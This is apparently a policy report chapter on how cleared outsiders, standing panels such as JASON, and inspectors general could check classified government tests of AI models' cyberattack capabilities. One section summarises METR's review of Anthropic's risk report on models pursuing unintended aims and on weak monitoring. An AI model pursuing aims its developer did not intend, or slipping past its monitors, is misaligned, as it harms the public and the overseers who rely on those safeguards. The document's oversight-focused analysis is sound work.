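DHS received the committee's draft in January 2008 to check it for secrets. Under the department's procedure, the people who had produced the original work checked the draft first, followed by security officials and senior leaders. Staff used this review to write their technical rebuttal. Attachments published by DHS show that in May, experts whom the department had asked to respond to the draft wrote to the president of the National Academy of Sciences. The report came out on 26 September.

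The main criticisms survived, and DHS declassified parts of its assessment so that the committee could discuss them in public. DHS also put its rebuttal online, so readers can compare the two sides.

In *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report* (2008), DHS promised to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations, which left it to decide which ones qualified. It kept producing such assessments. According to GAO's *Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Risk Assessments* (2012), DHS had spent at least $70 million on more than 20 of them since 2004. A later GAO report found that officials were still using the bioterrorism assessment to choose research projects, but DHS had revised it by then, so its continued use doesn't mean that DHS ignored the committee. Still, a cleared review is only advice unless someone with authority over the agency follows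 up on it.

### Terms to settle before the review starts

#### Who picks the reviewers and sets the question

The agency under review should not pick its own reviewers. NIST's invitations in 1993 show that even a fair list of invitees may not produce a representative panel. People who object to secret technology on principle are more likely to refuse a clearance, so those who accept may be more sympathetic to the agency than experts as a whole.

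An outside body such as the National Academies is a better choice, although the sponsor still has some influence. According to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA 2016), Academies staff agree the questions, cost and duration with the sponsor, and a governing board must then approve them. Outside experts can also have interests. DHS complained that the committee's chair had been presenting an alternative model at conferences, and that the draft report recommended that model. Experts often have a favourite method, so reviewers should declare theirs at the start.

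If officials block a reviewer by refusing a clearance or deciding that the reviewer has no need to know, the body commissioning the review should ask for the refusal in writing and publish the number of refusals.

The question put to reviewers needs as much care as the choice of reviewers. The Skipjack reviewers published a verdict on the cipher while the rest of the system was still being designed. DHS, by contrast, objected that its committee had gone beyond the question, because over a third of the recommendations concerned the scope of the assessment and DHS had asked only about method. A good compromise is to name one finding and let the reviewers report anything that could make it wrong. If the finding is that a model can disrupt water utilities, they could report problems with the password, the replicas and the pumps as well as the hacking.

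#### What the reviewers see

Reviewers need the raw logs, because a summary will repeat any mistake the testers made. They can check a random sample instead of reading every log, but they should draw the sample themselves. If five of the 34 breaches in the water example were scoring errors, reviewers who checked ten breaches at random would have about an 85% chance of finding at least one error.

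Reviewers also need the results of the failed runs. Suppose the testers tried five ways of instructing the model, and four of them each breached fewer than ten of the 40 replicas. The fifth breached 34, and the report included only that result. The figure would be accurate, but it would describe what the model can do when experts instruct it. If the testers had refined the fifth method on the same 40 replicas, the method might also do worse on new ones.

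At least one reviewer should know industrial control systems and spend time with the replicas, since a diagram may not show that an alarm is disconnected. The reviewers should also be able to interview the testers without their managers present. The Skipjack reviewers quoted the head of the NSA's evaluation team, who believed that no attack would work better than trying every key, but they did not report whether any of his evaluators disagreed.

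#### Whether they can rerun the tests

The Skipjack reviewers ran their own tests, so some of their evidence did not come from NSA briefings. But they used an NSA computer and had help from NSA staff. Reviewers in that position can add test cases whose answers they already know. For example, they could include one replica with no known way in and another with an obvious one, and check that the results differ.

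The written report on the bioterrorism assessment did not contain a complete mathematical model, so nobody could have recalculated the results from it. DHS wrote a complete model only after the committee asked for it. Before the first meeting, reviewers should request everything they need to reproduce the main figure.

The government gets 30 days of early access to an AI model, and clearing a new reviewer can take longer than that. By the time the reviewers arrive, the agency may no longer have the version it tested, so it should get the developer's permission at the start to keep that version or to borrow it again for a review.

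Blaze's work suggests that once a model is on sale, officials could also, at little cost, give researchers without clearances a replica that contains nothing sensitive and let them publish what they find. These researchers would know nothing about the secret test, but they might notice a problem that a panel briefed by the testers had missed.

#### Who owns the report and who can cut it

The five Skipjack reviewers held the copyright in their report, and the National Academies published the bioterrorism review themselves. If the agency owns the report, it can withhold it. Reviewers who own their report still can't publish classified information, so someone has to check the draft for it.

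The person who decides what to cut from the public version of the review should not come from the team that ran the tests. The terms of the review should allow cuts only for classified information, set a deadline, and require the agency to explain what damage each deleted passage would do. Reviewers should also be free to withdraw their names if the cuts make the public version misleading.

The agency still needs a chance to correct mistakes, and DHS's complaint about the disease model shows why. It should send its corrections separately from the security review and publish any that the reviewers reject. At least one of the report's peer reviewers should have a clearance and read the classified evidence.

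### Would FFRDCs be independent?

In the Federation of American Scientists' October 2026 proposal, Mingyan Liu recommends having federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs) assess the classified AI tests. Liu names MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, and the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing. These centres already have government contracts, secure buildings and technical staff, so they could start sooner than a new panel.

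Liu argues that the centres are independent because their agreements with their sponsors restrict outside work. The centres don't depend on money from AI companies and have nothing to gain from whether a model counts as covered. This is an advantage over reviewers paid by the developer.

But it only shows that FFRDCs are independent of the companies. Liu counts their existing relationships with the agencies that run the tests as a strength, but they are a weakness when the centres have to check those agencies. For example, the NSA sponsors the Center for Communications and Computing, so staff there who criticised an NSA finding would be criticising the agency that provides their work. Federal contracting rules require FFRDCs to be objective, and agreements of up to five years give them some protection from a sponsor's displeasure, but the sponsor still decides whether to renew.

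Liu would leave the final decision with federal agencies, as in FedRAMP, the government's approval programme for cloud services. FedRAMP's assessors check a company's product for officials. An FFRDC in a similar role would give the NSA a second opinion on the model. To check the NSA's finding, the FFRDC would also need the NSA's logs and permission to report disagreements outside the agency.

Using a centre with a different sponsor would help. Idaho National Laboratory is an FFRDC of the Energy Department, which is not one of the three departments in charge of the benchmarking. Its engineers, who destroyed the Aurora generator, also understand physical damage, which few hacking experts do. The laboratory would still depend on government money, so an FFRDC is probably most useful for rerunning tests, with outside experts interpreting the results.

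### METR's review of Anthropic

Private AI companies have begun to let outsiders see material they withhold from the public. On 20 October 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a review based on such access, *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm by pursuing aims the company did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct.

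But METR did not accept all the reasons behind the claim. It thought the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". If METR had said only that it agreed, readers would have missed all of this, including the implication that the risk could rise as models improve.

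METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these led METR to believe that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR could tell readers this without describing the examples, and cleared reviewers could do the same for a classified annex. They could write, for example, "The secret evidence makes us less confident in the finding." That would rarely help an attacker, and readers would know not to rely on the unclassified summary alone.

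The comparison is limited because Anthropic could choose to show METR its own examples, but no company can give a reviewer access to the NSA's logs. METR's review also can't establish that Anthropic shared everything relevant, because Anthropic decided what to share. A review of an agency would have the same problem if the agency selected the samples, which is a good reason to let reviewers choose their own.

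### Why the companies' auditors can't do this job

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The deadline implements a voluntary accord they signed with President Trump in September. It could give the impression that outsiders will soon check the government's tests as well.

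The auditors check whether a company, for example, followed its own safety rules or restricted access to a dangerous model. They can do this from the company's records, which the company can open to anyone it hires. But the NSA's results belong to the government, and the company may not have seen them. Even an auditor with a Top Secret clearance could see them only if an official decided that the audit required them.

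The auditors could still confirm which version of a model the company gave the NSA and whether its safeguards were on. They could also compare the company's own results with any that the government had shared, and a cleared reviewer could then look into any differences. How much auditors will check is uncertain, because the minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the hiring deadline.

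### Signs of a weak review

Someone without a clearance can still learn a lot about a review from its public report. These are reasons for doubt:

- The reviewers list the briefings they attended but no logs or data that they examined.
- The agency had already announced a policy that depended on the answer, as the White House had with Clipper.
- The conclusion covers a whole system when the tests covered one part.
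- The reviewers give a verdict without saying how close the result was or what would have changed their minds.
- All the reviewers work for the agency, its contractors or companies with a product at stake.
- The report doesn't say who checked it for secrets or how much they removed.
- The reviewers promised a second report on the harder questions, and it never came out.

A short review isn't necessarily weak. The Skipjack reviewers had five weeks and acknowledged how little they could do in that time, so a careful reader could judge how much to trust them. The bioterrorism committee had about two years and still faced a dispute over whether it had examined the right disease model.

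## Asking JASON or another standing panel

A standing panel, like an FFRDC, lets an agency have an AI finding checked without first recruiting and clearing new experts. The US government has had three panels that might do this. JASON, a self-governing group of scientists, is the most independent, but it may not be able to take new requests now. The Pentagon merged its Defense Science Board into a new board in January 2026. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed all members of its Cyber Safety Review Board in January 2025.

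### How a JASON study works

JASON has about 70 members, who serve alongside their normal jobs, mostly at universities. The group began with physicists but now covers other fields, and many members keep their membership private. MITRE, a non-profit that runs several federally funded research centres, manages the group. A Pentagon notice about managing JASON, summarised in Govly's *JASON Advisory Group Program Management, Logistics, and Security Support Services* (2026), covers clearances up to the level needed for compartmented intelligence and special access programmes.

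An agency commissions a JASON study by placing a task order, a contract for one piece of work, under MITRE's larger contract with the Pentagon. Any government agency can do this, according to an official quoted in *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel* (Aftergood, 2019). Past sponsors include the CIA, the Census Bureau and the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that looks after nuclear weapons.

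JASON's members do most of their work over six to eight weeks in summer, traditionally in La Jolla, California. Officials and outside experts brief them, then a small team does its own calculations and writes a report for the sponsor. According to HigherGov, a site that tracks federal contracts, the group also meets at other times of the year and writes shorter "letter studies" as well as full reports.

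This timetable is too slow for a decision about launching a model. An agency that reached a finding in September might have to wait until the next summer for a full study, while the government's early access to a model lasts at most 30 days. JASON would be more useful for checking the test method, which the agency will apply to many models.

### Who controls the question and the report

The agency that pays largely decides what JASON studies. MITRE prepares proposals on the topics that agencies want to sponsor, so JASON's members can try to improve a question before they start, but they can't make an agency ask one. The NSA has little reason to pay for criticism of its own tests. Another sponsor, such as the Energy Department, could ask about those tests, though the NSA would probably still have to agree that JASON needed to see its logs.

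Congress can require a JASON study by law. The defence law for 2010 required the Pentagon to have JASON examine how well American missile defences could tell real warheads from decoys, according to Foster's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 117–13*. The law for 2020 called for JASON studies of electronic warfare and of options for replacing a nuclear warhead, as FAS noted. A future law could order a study of the AI benchmarking and require the NSA to hand over the evidence.

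JASON members have sometimes started a study themselves. In early 1967, talk of using nuclear weapons in Vietnam alarmed some of them. The talk included a senior officer's remark, relayed in POGO's *JASON and the Bureaucrats*, that it might be good to "toss in a nuke from time to time". Dyson, Gomer and two other scientists wrote a secret report arguing that using them would hurt the United States more than it helped. The public could not read the report until 2003.

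Members would find it harder to do the same with an AI finding. In 1967 they could work out much of the answer from military facts they already knew. A study of an NSA test would depend on the agency's logs, and without a sponsor the members would have no money and no official need to know. They could still use public evidence to write a paper on how to test models well.

The sponsor also controls what becomes public. FAS's *JASON Abides* reports that most of the group's work is classified or otherwise restricted. A sponsor may withhold even an unclassified report. The Department of Agriculture refused to release a 2016 JASON study of methods for estimating crop production, saying it was part of the department's internal deliberations. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, gave the same reason for withholding an unclassified study of threats to satellites, and added that the study contained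 export-controlled information, according to FAS.

Unusually for a government panel, JASON chooses its own members, so an agency can't fill it with friendly experts. An agency can, however, stop funding it. In 2002 DARPA, its sponsor at the time, tried to pick new members. JASON refused and lost its contract, then found another sponsor in the Pentagon. Physics Today's *JASON Back in Business with New Defense Contract* (2002) put the new contract at $3.3 million.

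### The plutonium study of 2006

JASON's study of ageing plutonium shows how a panel can publish a useful conclusion from secret evidence. Most American nuclear weapons contain a pit, a hollow plutonium shell that starts the explosion. Radioactive decay slowly damages the plutonium and leaves tiny amounts of helium in it. Officials had estimated that pits would last at least 45 to 60 years. If that was right, the government would soon have to start replacing thousands of them.

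Scientists at the Los Alamos and Livermore weapons laboratories tried to measure the damage in advance by making plutonium age faster. They mixed ordinary weapons plutonium, which has a half-life of about 24,000 years, with a few per cent of a type with a half-life of only 88 years. The mixture aged roughly 16 times as fast, so four years in the laboratory represented about 64 years in a weapon. The scientists also compared these samples with old pits, reanalysed data from past underground nuclear tests, and used computer models to estimate how much ageing each design could tolerate.

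NNSA asked JASON to check the laboratories' work. The group's report, *Pit Lifetime*, concluded that most types of pit would last at least 100 years, and that the laboratories had clear ways to deal with the types that had shorter estimated lifetimes. NNSA published the conclusions in November 2006 but kept the details of each weapon secret.

The public could therefore learn the number, the exception and the remedy without learning which weapons were weakest. They could also see that the conclusion covered only the ageing of plutonium, and that other parts might fail sooner. A public summary of an AI assessment could follow the same pattern: "The model breached most types of replica control system but failed against the rest. Owners of the types it breached can protect them with an available update."

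The 100-year figure was partly an extrapolation. The oldest real pits were less than 50 years old, and the artificially aged samples were equivalent to little more than 60 years of aging, so the experts had to assume that nothing new would go wrong later. In 2012 Livermore reported that samples had reached an equivalent age of 150 years without unexpected changes. This supports the 2006 conclusion about the metal, although the samples were not complete weapons.

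The study also shows that an agency may publish advice it finds inconvenient. NNSA wanted to build new warheads with new pits, and critics used the report to argue that there was no hurry. But the agency published less when JASON returned to the subject in 2019. Defense Daily's *NNSA Extends JASONs Contract for One Year* described the new study as classified, and NNSA released only a short letter. In it, JASON urged the government to restart pit production as quickly as possible and complained that research on ageing had not had enough priority. The letter gave no new estimate of how long pits would last, so readers could not tell whether the evidence had become worse or JASON had become more cautious.

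### The Cuban sounds study of 2018

From late 2016, American diplomats in Havana reported hearing strange, piercing noises and then suffering headaches, dizziness and trouble concentrating. The State Department called the incidents attacks and expelled 15 Cuban diplomats. In 2018 it asked JASON to study recordings of the noises and consider what could have caused both the sounds and the symptoms.

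JASON reported in November 2018 that the noises in at least eight of the 21 original incidents most likely came from insects. The best match was the Indies short-tailed cricket, which makes a loud, fast and very regular call. The group found that no single energy source could plausibly have produced both the recordings and the reported injuries, and judged it very unlikely that microwaves or ultrasound were involved. It did not establish what had made people ill, but suggested that psychological effects might explain some of the illness.

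The State Department kept the report secret. BuzzFeed News obtained a redacted copy through a freedom-of-information request and published it in September 2021.

By then outsiders had already identified the cricket. The Associated Press had published one recording in 2017, and two biologists, Alexander Stubbs and Fernando Montealegre-Zapata, compared it with a library of insect calls. In January 2019 they reported that it matched the same species. The pulses in the recording were less regularly timed than those in the library, but when the biologists played the call inside a room, echoes off the walls produced a similar pattern. They did this with only one of the recordings and no clearance, much as Matt Blaze had found the flaw in Clipper using only test cards.

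In December 2020, while JASON's report was still secret, a National Academies committee also working for the State Department concluded instead that pulsed radio-frequency energy was the most plausible explanation for the most distinctive cases. JASON had concentrated on the sounds and the committee on the symptoms. Both might have been right about their own evidence, since a diplomat could hear a cricket and be injured by something else. Because only the Academies' report was public, outside scientists could not compare the two arguments.

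Later assessments did not settle the matter either. In March 2023 most of the intelligence agencies that had examined the cases judged it very unlikely that a foreign adversary was responsible. This was closer to JASON's view, but an earlier expert panel working for the agencies had found that pulsed electromagnetic energy could plausibly explain some cases. In January 2025 two agencies became more open to the idea that a foreign country had developed a weapon using such energy.

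JASON's finding about the recordings has held up much better than any broad theory of the illness. A claim about an AI test, such as "the model disrupted the pump", also combines an observation with a cause. Reviewers might confirm that the pump stopped and still disagree about whether the model stopped it.

### What JASON has published on AI and cybersecurity

JASON's public work on these subjects is mostly old. Its 2010 report for the Pentagon, *Science of Cyber-Security*, argued that the field has few fixed laws because people design both the computers and the attacks. It recommended borrowing methods from subjects such as epidemiology and economics, and proposed research centres where scientists could repeat one another's experiments.

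In January 2017 JASON published a study of AI research for the Pentagon. The group welcomed the progress of deep learning, the method behind today's models, but warned that engineers could not easily show how such systems would behave in unfamiliar conditions. It also thought human-level general AI was getting far more attention than the small amount of serious research on it justified. That second judgement has dated badly, but anyone testing a model still faces the first problem. In another 2017 report, JASON called for rigorous testing of AI in health care before doctors relied on it.

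In 2019 NNSA paid JASON for a more relevant study, on what Defense Daily called "cybersecurity of operating equipment". This sounds close to protecting pumps and generators, but NNSA does not seem to have published the results.

#### Whether its members suit the job

JASON's members would probably be good at checking whether the numbers support a conclusion. A physicist or statistician could spot duplicate replicas, selective reporting or a result that depends on an expert's guess. The plutonium study required similar skills, because members had to judge whether a few years of measurements could support a claim covering a century.

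JASON's members may be weaker on how current AI models behave, because many of the people who know the most about it work for AI companies. Few academics have attacked a control network or run a water plant, and outsiders can't check how many members have because the full membership list is not public. A sponsor could fill the gaps by having hackers and plant engineers work with JASON's team, but it should let JASON approve them.

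A former intelligence official told Defense News in 2019 that they had come across only one JASON study in more than a decade, and that its findings "didn't really represent reality". This is one anonymous opinion about one unnamed study. In the same article, former Pentagon official Loren DeJonge Schulman asked a more useful question, which was whether officials had understood and acted on JASON's advice.

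### Cancelled in 2019 and uncertain in 2026

JASON is cheap by Pentagon standards. Levinson calculated in *Pentagon's Advisory Group, JASON, Survives Another Competition* that the government had spent an average of $6.6 million a year on it since 2014. But JASON depends on a single main contract, which the Pentagon controls.

In late March 2019, days before that contract ended, the Pentagon's research and engineering office cancelled plans for a new one. Its spokeswoman said the office needed only one study and that cancelling made the most economic sense. The decision also cut off other agencies, which had ordered their studies through the same contract. Steven Aftergood, who studied government secrecy at the Federation of American Scientists, speculated that JASON's disagreements with government policy had played a part (Physics World, *Last-minute intervention saves JASON government advisory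 panel from closure*, 2019), but nobody has produced evidence of that.

NNSA had been discussing work with JASON and did not want to lose it, so it stepped in with an eight-month contract for studies of plutonium, cybersecurity and the detection of nuclear explosions at high altitude. Defense Daily valued the contract at $5 million. In December 2019 Congress ordered the Pentagon to take JASON back and moved responsibility to the office in charge of buying weapons. U.S. Congress' *Conference report to Accompany S. 1790* (2019) states that the negotiators expected one agreement that would cover many studies and be open to other agencies.

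The Pentagon complied slowly. It requested no money for JASON for 2021, so the House of Representatives added $3 million for overheads. In February 2021 the Pentagon gave MITRE a new contract worth up to about $47 million.

By March 2026 agencies had used 98% of that money. According to GovContractFinder's *Justification and Approval for Department of War's JASON Program* (2026), the Pentagon decided to raise the limit and extended the period for placing orders from 31 March to 27 August. In May it asked which research centres might want to manage JASON next. HigherGov's *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete* lists 4 June as the deadline for replies. The request did not commit the Pentagon to a new contract.

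There is no known public record of a successor contract. Only the period for placing new orders ended on 27 August, so JASON did not have to close then. A separate order, worth up to $7 million, pays MITRE to manage the group until 28 February 2027, according to HigherGov (2026). If the Pentagon has not replaced or extended the main contract, members can finish existing studies, but agencies can't order new ones under that contract. Anyone proposing a JASON review of an AI test should first ask the Pentagon which contract could pay for the review.

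A Senate bill could make JASON's position more secure. Section 213 of the draft defence law for 2027, reproduced by Bill Sponsor, would remove wording that lets the Pentagon pay only part of JASON's overheads, although agencies that use the group regularly could contribute. It would also return JASON to the research and engineering office that dropped it in 2019. The Senate Armed Services Committee sent the bill to the full Senate in June, but it had not become law by July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026).

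### The Defense Science Board and its successor

The Defense Science Board advised the Pentagon from 1956 until 2026. Pentagon leaders set the board's questions and chose its members, who included former officials and executives as well as academics. The board therefore had closer ties to the Pentagon than JASON has, but also knew more about how the Pentagon bought and used technology.

Some of the board's work would help with AI tests. In 2013, after an 18-month study, it published *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat*, which warned that the Pentagon could not be confident that its critical computer systems would keep working under attack by a sophisticated enemy. The report sorted attackers into six tiers. Attackers in the bottom two tiers exploit known flaws, but those in the lowest rely on tools that others have built, while those in the second can write their own.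 The middle two tiers can find unknown flaws, and the top two can create new ones, for example by tampering with equipment before the customer receives it. An AI assessment could use the same scale to explain what a model adds. For example, saying that a model lets a bottom-tier attacker find unknown flaws is much clearer than saying that it increases the cyber threat.

The board also kept part of that study from the public. The *Washington Post* later reported that a confidential version listed more than two dozen weapons systems whose designs hackers had obtained. The public version could warn about the general weakness without including the list.

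On 29 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth approved merging the Defense Science Board with the Defense Innovation Board, which had advised the Pentagon on adopting commercial technology. The War Department (2026) promised that the new Science, Technology and Innovation Board would bring "speed and clarity". By the end of March the board had at least one member, a former George Washington University student whose appointment the university announced in *EEM Grad Tom Mooney Appointed* (2026).

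The board is active and scheduled a three-day closed meeting for May, according to the Department of Defense's *Science, Technology and Innovation Board; Notice of Federal advisory Committee Meeting* (2026). The Senate's draft defence law would have it study the use of online software on classified networks. Congress could have it study an AI question in the same way.

But the new board would be a weak check on the Pentagon, which includes the NSA. The department can replace the members at any time. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin dismissed hundreds of people from its advisory boards in 2021, and Hegseth cleared the boards again in 2025. The department can also drop advice it has accepted. It adopted the Defense Innovation Board's ethical principles for AI in 2020, but its AI strategy of January 2026 did not mention them, as Defense One (2026) pointed out. The board might still give Hegseth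 or his deputies a useful second opinion if they wanted one.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The Cyber Safety Review Board investigated major hacking incidents, somewhat as crash investigators study air accidents. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021, and DHS ran it. Its roughly 15 members came from government agencies and from technology and security companies. It could not punish anyone or force companies to give evidence.

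Its best-known review concerned an attack on Microsoft in 2023. Hackers linked to China obtained a digital key that Microsoft had created in 2016 and used it to read email at 22 organisations, including about 60,000 messages from the State Department. In a public report in 2024, the board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was inadequate. Microsoft had said in a blog post that the key probably leaked through a crash report, but it later found no evidence for this. It corrected the post only after the board repeatedly asked about it.

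That kind of persistence would be valuable in a review of an AI test. The board also showed that officials and company experts could produce a blunt public report on a sensitive subject. However, it was set up to study incidents. It could have investigated how a model helped someone break into a water utility, but a secret finding that a model *might* do so would have been outside its normal work. Its private-sector members could also have had a financial interest in a finding about a competitor.

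DHS dismissed the whole board on 20 January 2025, along with the members of its other advisory committees. The board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American telephone companies, and never published a report on it. DHS told the dismissed members they could reapply. It is unclear whether DHS has appointed anyone since, so a reviewer can't count on the board being available.

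## Using inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office

Unlike a panel such as JASON, which sees only the evidence its sponsor shares, an inspector general has a legal right to the agency's records and can open an inquiry without a request. Inspectors general are good at establishing who did what and whether they followed the rules. They seldom judge whether a technical conclusion is true, although they can hire experts who could. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, has less access to intelligence agencies, but in 2026 it tested four AI chatbots itself.

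### What an inspector general can demand

The inspector general law, part of the U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees* title, gives inspectors general timely access to all records about the programmes they oversee. That right overrides other laws, except those in which Congress specifically limits an inspector general's access. NSA officials therefore can't withhold a test log from their inspector general just because it is Top Secret, though the staff who read it need the right clearances.

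Inspectors general can take sworn statements, and federal employees generally have to cooperate or risk discipline. Inspectors general can also subpoena documents from companies, and a court can enforce the subpoena, but they have to get documents from federal agencies through ordinary requests. Under the U.S. Code, the Pentagon's inspector general can also subpoena testimony from people who don't work for the government, such as a contractor's engineer, after giving the Attorney General seven days' notice.

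If an agency unreasonably refuses an inspector general's request, the inspector general must report the refusal to the head of the agency. If the head ordered the refusal, reporting it is little help, and the inspector general would have to turn to Congress.

An inspector general who recommends a change sends the recommendation to the agency head, the relevant congressional committees and whoever asked for the review. Congress also gets a report on the office's work twice a year. If an inspector general urgently reports a serious problem, the agency head has seven days to send the report to Congress. These reporting duties do not allow an inspector general to publish classified information.

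After an audit, the agency head has six months to decide how to act on the findings and a year to finish. If the agency misses the second deadline, the inspector general must keep listing the matter in the twice-yearly reports. The assessed AI model could be obsolete long before then.

### When a secretary can stop an inquiry

An agency head normally may not block an inspector general. Congress has made national security exceptions that cover most of the offices that could examine the AI tests.

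| Inspector general | Who can stop an inquiry | What Congress must get |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | Secretary of War | A statement from the inspector general within 30 days, then the secretary's reasons within another 30 |
| Homeland Security | Secretary of Homeland Security | The secretary's written reasons, which the inspector general receives within 7 days and sends on with a response within 30 |
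| Treasury | Secretary of the Treasury | The secretary's written reasons, which the inspector general sends on within 30 days |
| Intelligence community | Director of National Intelligence | The director's reasons, sent to the intelligence committees within 7 days |

An NSA test would almost certainly count as an intelligence matter, so the Secretary of War could stop the Pentagon's inspector general from examining it after deciding that this was necessary to preserve national security. The U.S. Code also lets the Treasury Secretary protect policy deliberations that could move markets if disclosed, and a ruling on an AI company's best model might well do that.

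These notices go to committees, not to the public, so an outsider may never learn that a secretary has stopped an inquiry. But the secretary has to justify the decision to people who control the department's budget. An official who wants to avoid that might answer requests slowly instead.

The inspector general law does not give the Commerce Secretary a similar power to stop a review. Anyone who asks the NSA's own inspector general for a review should find out at the start who could stop it.

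### Who could examine the whole programme

No single office can demand all the records, because the work is spread across several agencies:

- The NSA's inspector general could examine the tests and the director's decisions about which models count as covered.
- The Pentagon's inspector general could examine the same things, along with the Secretary of War's part in designing the tests.
- The Homeland Security inspector general covers CISA, which shares responsibility for the tests and would pass warnings to utilities.
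- The Treasury inspector general covers that department's share of the work.
- The Commerce inspector general covers CAISSI, including its response to the instruction to stop publishing.
- The intelligence community's inspector general covers programmes under the Director of National Intelligence.

The White House has no inspector general. That is a serious gap, because the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser both worked on the voluntary framework.

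A joint review can fill some of the other gaps. The inspectors general agree on the questions, and each collects evidence from their own agency. They then combine the evidence in one classified report and publish what they can. Any inspector general can also ask another federal agency for information or help, which the agency must provide as far as is practicable and lawful.

In July 2009, the inspectors general of the NSA, the CIA, the Pentagon, the Justice Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence published an unclassified report on the secret surveillance programme that President Bush authorised after the attacks of September 2001. Congress had ordered the review. The inspectors general interviewed about 200 people, but several important former officials refused to talk, including former Attorney General John Ashcroft and former CIA director George Tenet. The full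 classified version was not released until 2015, with redactions.

A joint review of the AI tests could follow the same plan, and Congress could require it by law. Without such a law, any inspector general could decline to take part, and a secretary could stop their department's share of the work.

### The leaked grid analysis

The Energy Department's inspector general once investigated a government finding about a threat to infrastructure, and the investigation shows what these offices do well and what they do poorly.

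In early 2013 the chairman of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates the reliability of the power grid, told his staff to identify the most critical electrical substations and simulate their failure. The *Wall Street Journal* reported on the analysis in March 2014, after the chairman had left office. The claim, as the Durango Herald summarised it, was that an attack on just nine substations could cause cascading outages across all three of the country's power networks. Power Magazine's *OIG* reported that Senators Mary Landrieu and Lisa Murkowski asked the inspector general to investigate the leak.

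#### What the inspectors established

The final report by the Department of Energy's Office of Inspector General, *Review of Controls for Protecting Nonpublic Information* (2015), gives a detailed account of who knew what and when. An agency that may hold unmarked classified information is supposed to get a classification decision within 30 days, but the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) took about a year. The inspectors found at least four occasions when someone had questioned whether the analysis should be classified, starting in July 2013, when staff raised the question after a briefing at the National Security Council.

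Senior FERC officials said they couldn't remember the July discussion, but the inspectors had the email about it. The former chairman said nobody had told him the material might be classified, and that he considered it unclassified because it came from public sources. The inspectors found an October 2013 email in which he had objected to any classification unless FERC was "fully engaged and consulted". He did not recall writing it. His account contained no messages for part of that autumn, so the inspectors recovered some from his colleagues' accounts. They could not explain the gap or fully reconcile the two versions of events.

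The same methods would work on an AI test. If a tester had warned a manager that five of the 34 breaches in the water example were scoring errors, and the report still counted all 34, an inspector general could probably find the warning. The inspector general could also find out whether anyone wrote the scoring rule after seeing the results.

#### Where they struggled

The inspectors were less reliable on whether the analysis should have been secret. An inspector general has no authority to classify information, so they relied on two Energy Department experts. In April 2014, weeks into the inquiry, they issued an urgent alert, the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Review of Internal Controls for Protecting Non-Public Information* (2014), which stated that the experts had "confirmed" that at least one presentation should have been classified from the start. In August the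 department decided that the analysis was unclassified, and both experts agreed after seeing more information from FERC. The final report describes the experts' earlier advice more cautiously, as a view that the material may have contained secrets.

It was reasonable to lock up the documents while officials decided, but an inspector general who questions the markings on an AI report should let the experts read the whole file before announcing their conclusion. The Pentagon inspector general's 2013 evaluation of overclassification had a similar weakness.

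The inspectors noticed that officials had described the effects of losing nine substations in two very different ways. In 2013, FERC briefed industry, the White House and congressional staff on effects that some of its own staff called potentially devastating. When it asked for a classification decision in 2014, it called the same scenarios "hypothetical". The inspectors didn't test whether losing the nine substations would black out the country.

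The Energy Department's classification officials then said they doubted the result because the analysis assumed that the power stations under attack were running at full capacity, that every safety system failed and that nobody could restore the substations. Even under those assumptions, they said, parts of the grid would keep working as separate islands. The inspector general concluded that the officials had in effect discredited their own analysis.

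That doesn't show whether the analysis was wrong. Experts at FERC and two departments told the inspectors that classifying the analysis would have stopped them from sharing it with utilities, so officials had a reason to play down the danger. The inspector general said they could have shared a classified version with utility staff who had clearances. The report's five recommendations were about training, document handling and the power to classify, and none called for rerunning the grid model.

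An inspector general could go further in reviewing an AI finding, because the law allows the office to hire experts and pay outside organisations for studies. A Commerce or Pentagon inspector general could bring in two or three cleared engineers, chosen without the involvement of the agency under review, to rescore a sample of the logs.

### What a tester can do

If an NSA tester believes a finding about water systems is wrong, the simplest step is to put the objection in writing and ask for it to go in the file. If that fails, the tester can complain to an inspector general, who must keep the tester's name confidential unless revealing it is unavoidable. Managers may not punish the tester for the complaint unless the tester knew it was false or didn't care whether it was true.

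The U.S. Code also sets out a formal route to Congress for an "urgent concern". An employee or contractor of the NSA can report in writing to the inspector general of the Pentagon or of the intelligence community. The NSA's own inspector general can also accept the report on the Pentagon inspector general's behalf and must pass it on within seven days. Once the complainant confirms that he or she wants Congress to see the complaint, the inspector general has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible. If it does, the inspector general sends it to the head of the agency, who has seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees. A credible complaint should reach the committees within about three weeks of that confirmation.

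If the inspector general doesn't find the complaint credible, or passes on an inaccurate version, the tester can contact the intelligence committees directly. The tester must first notify the agency head through the inspector general and follow instructions on how to contact the committees securely. The tester may also tell a member of either committee that a complaint exists and when it was filed. No court can review how officials handle the complaint.

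The main difficulty is showing that a disputed test result is an "urgent concern." The law covers serious problems in intelligence activities, false statements to Congress about material facts, and reprisals, but excludes differences of opinion about public policy. A complaint that a test should have been scored differently might therefore not qualify. A tester would have a much stronger case if a manager had told the committee that 34 systems were compromised when the logs recorded 29.

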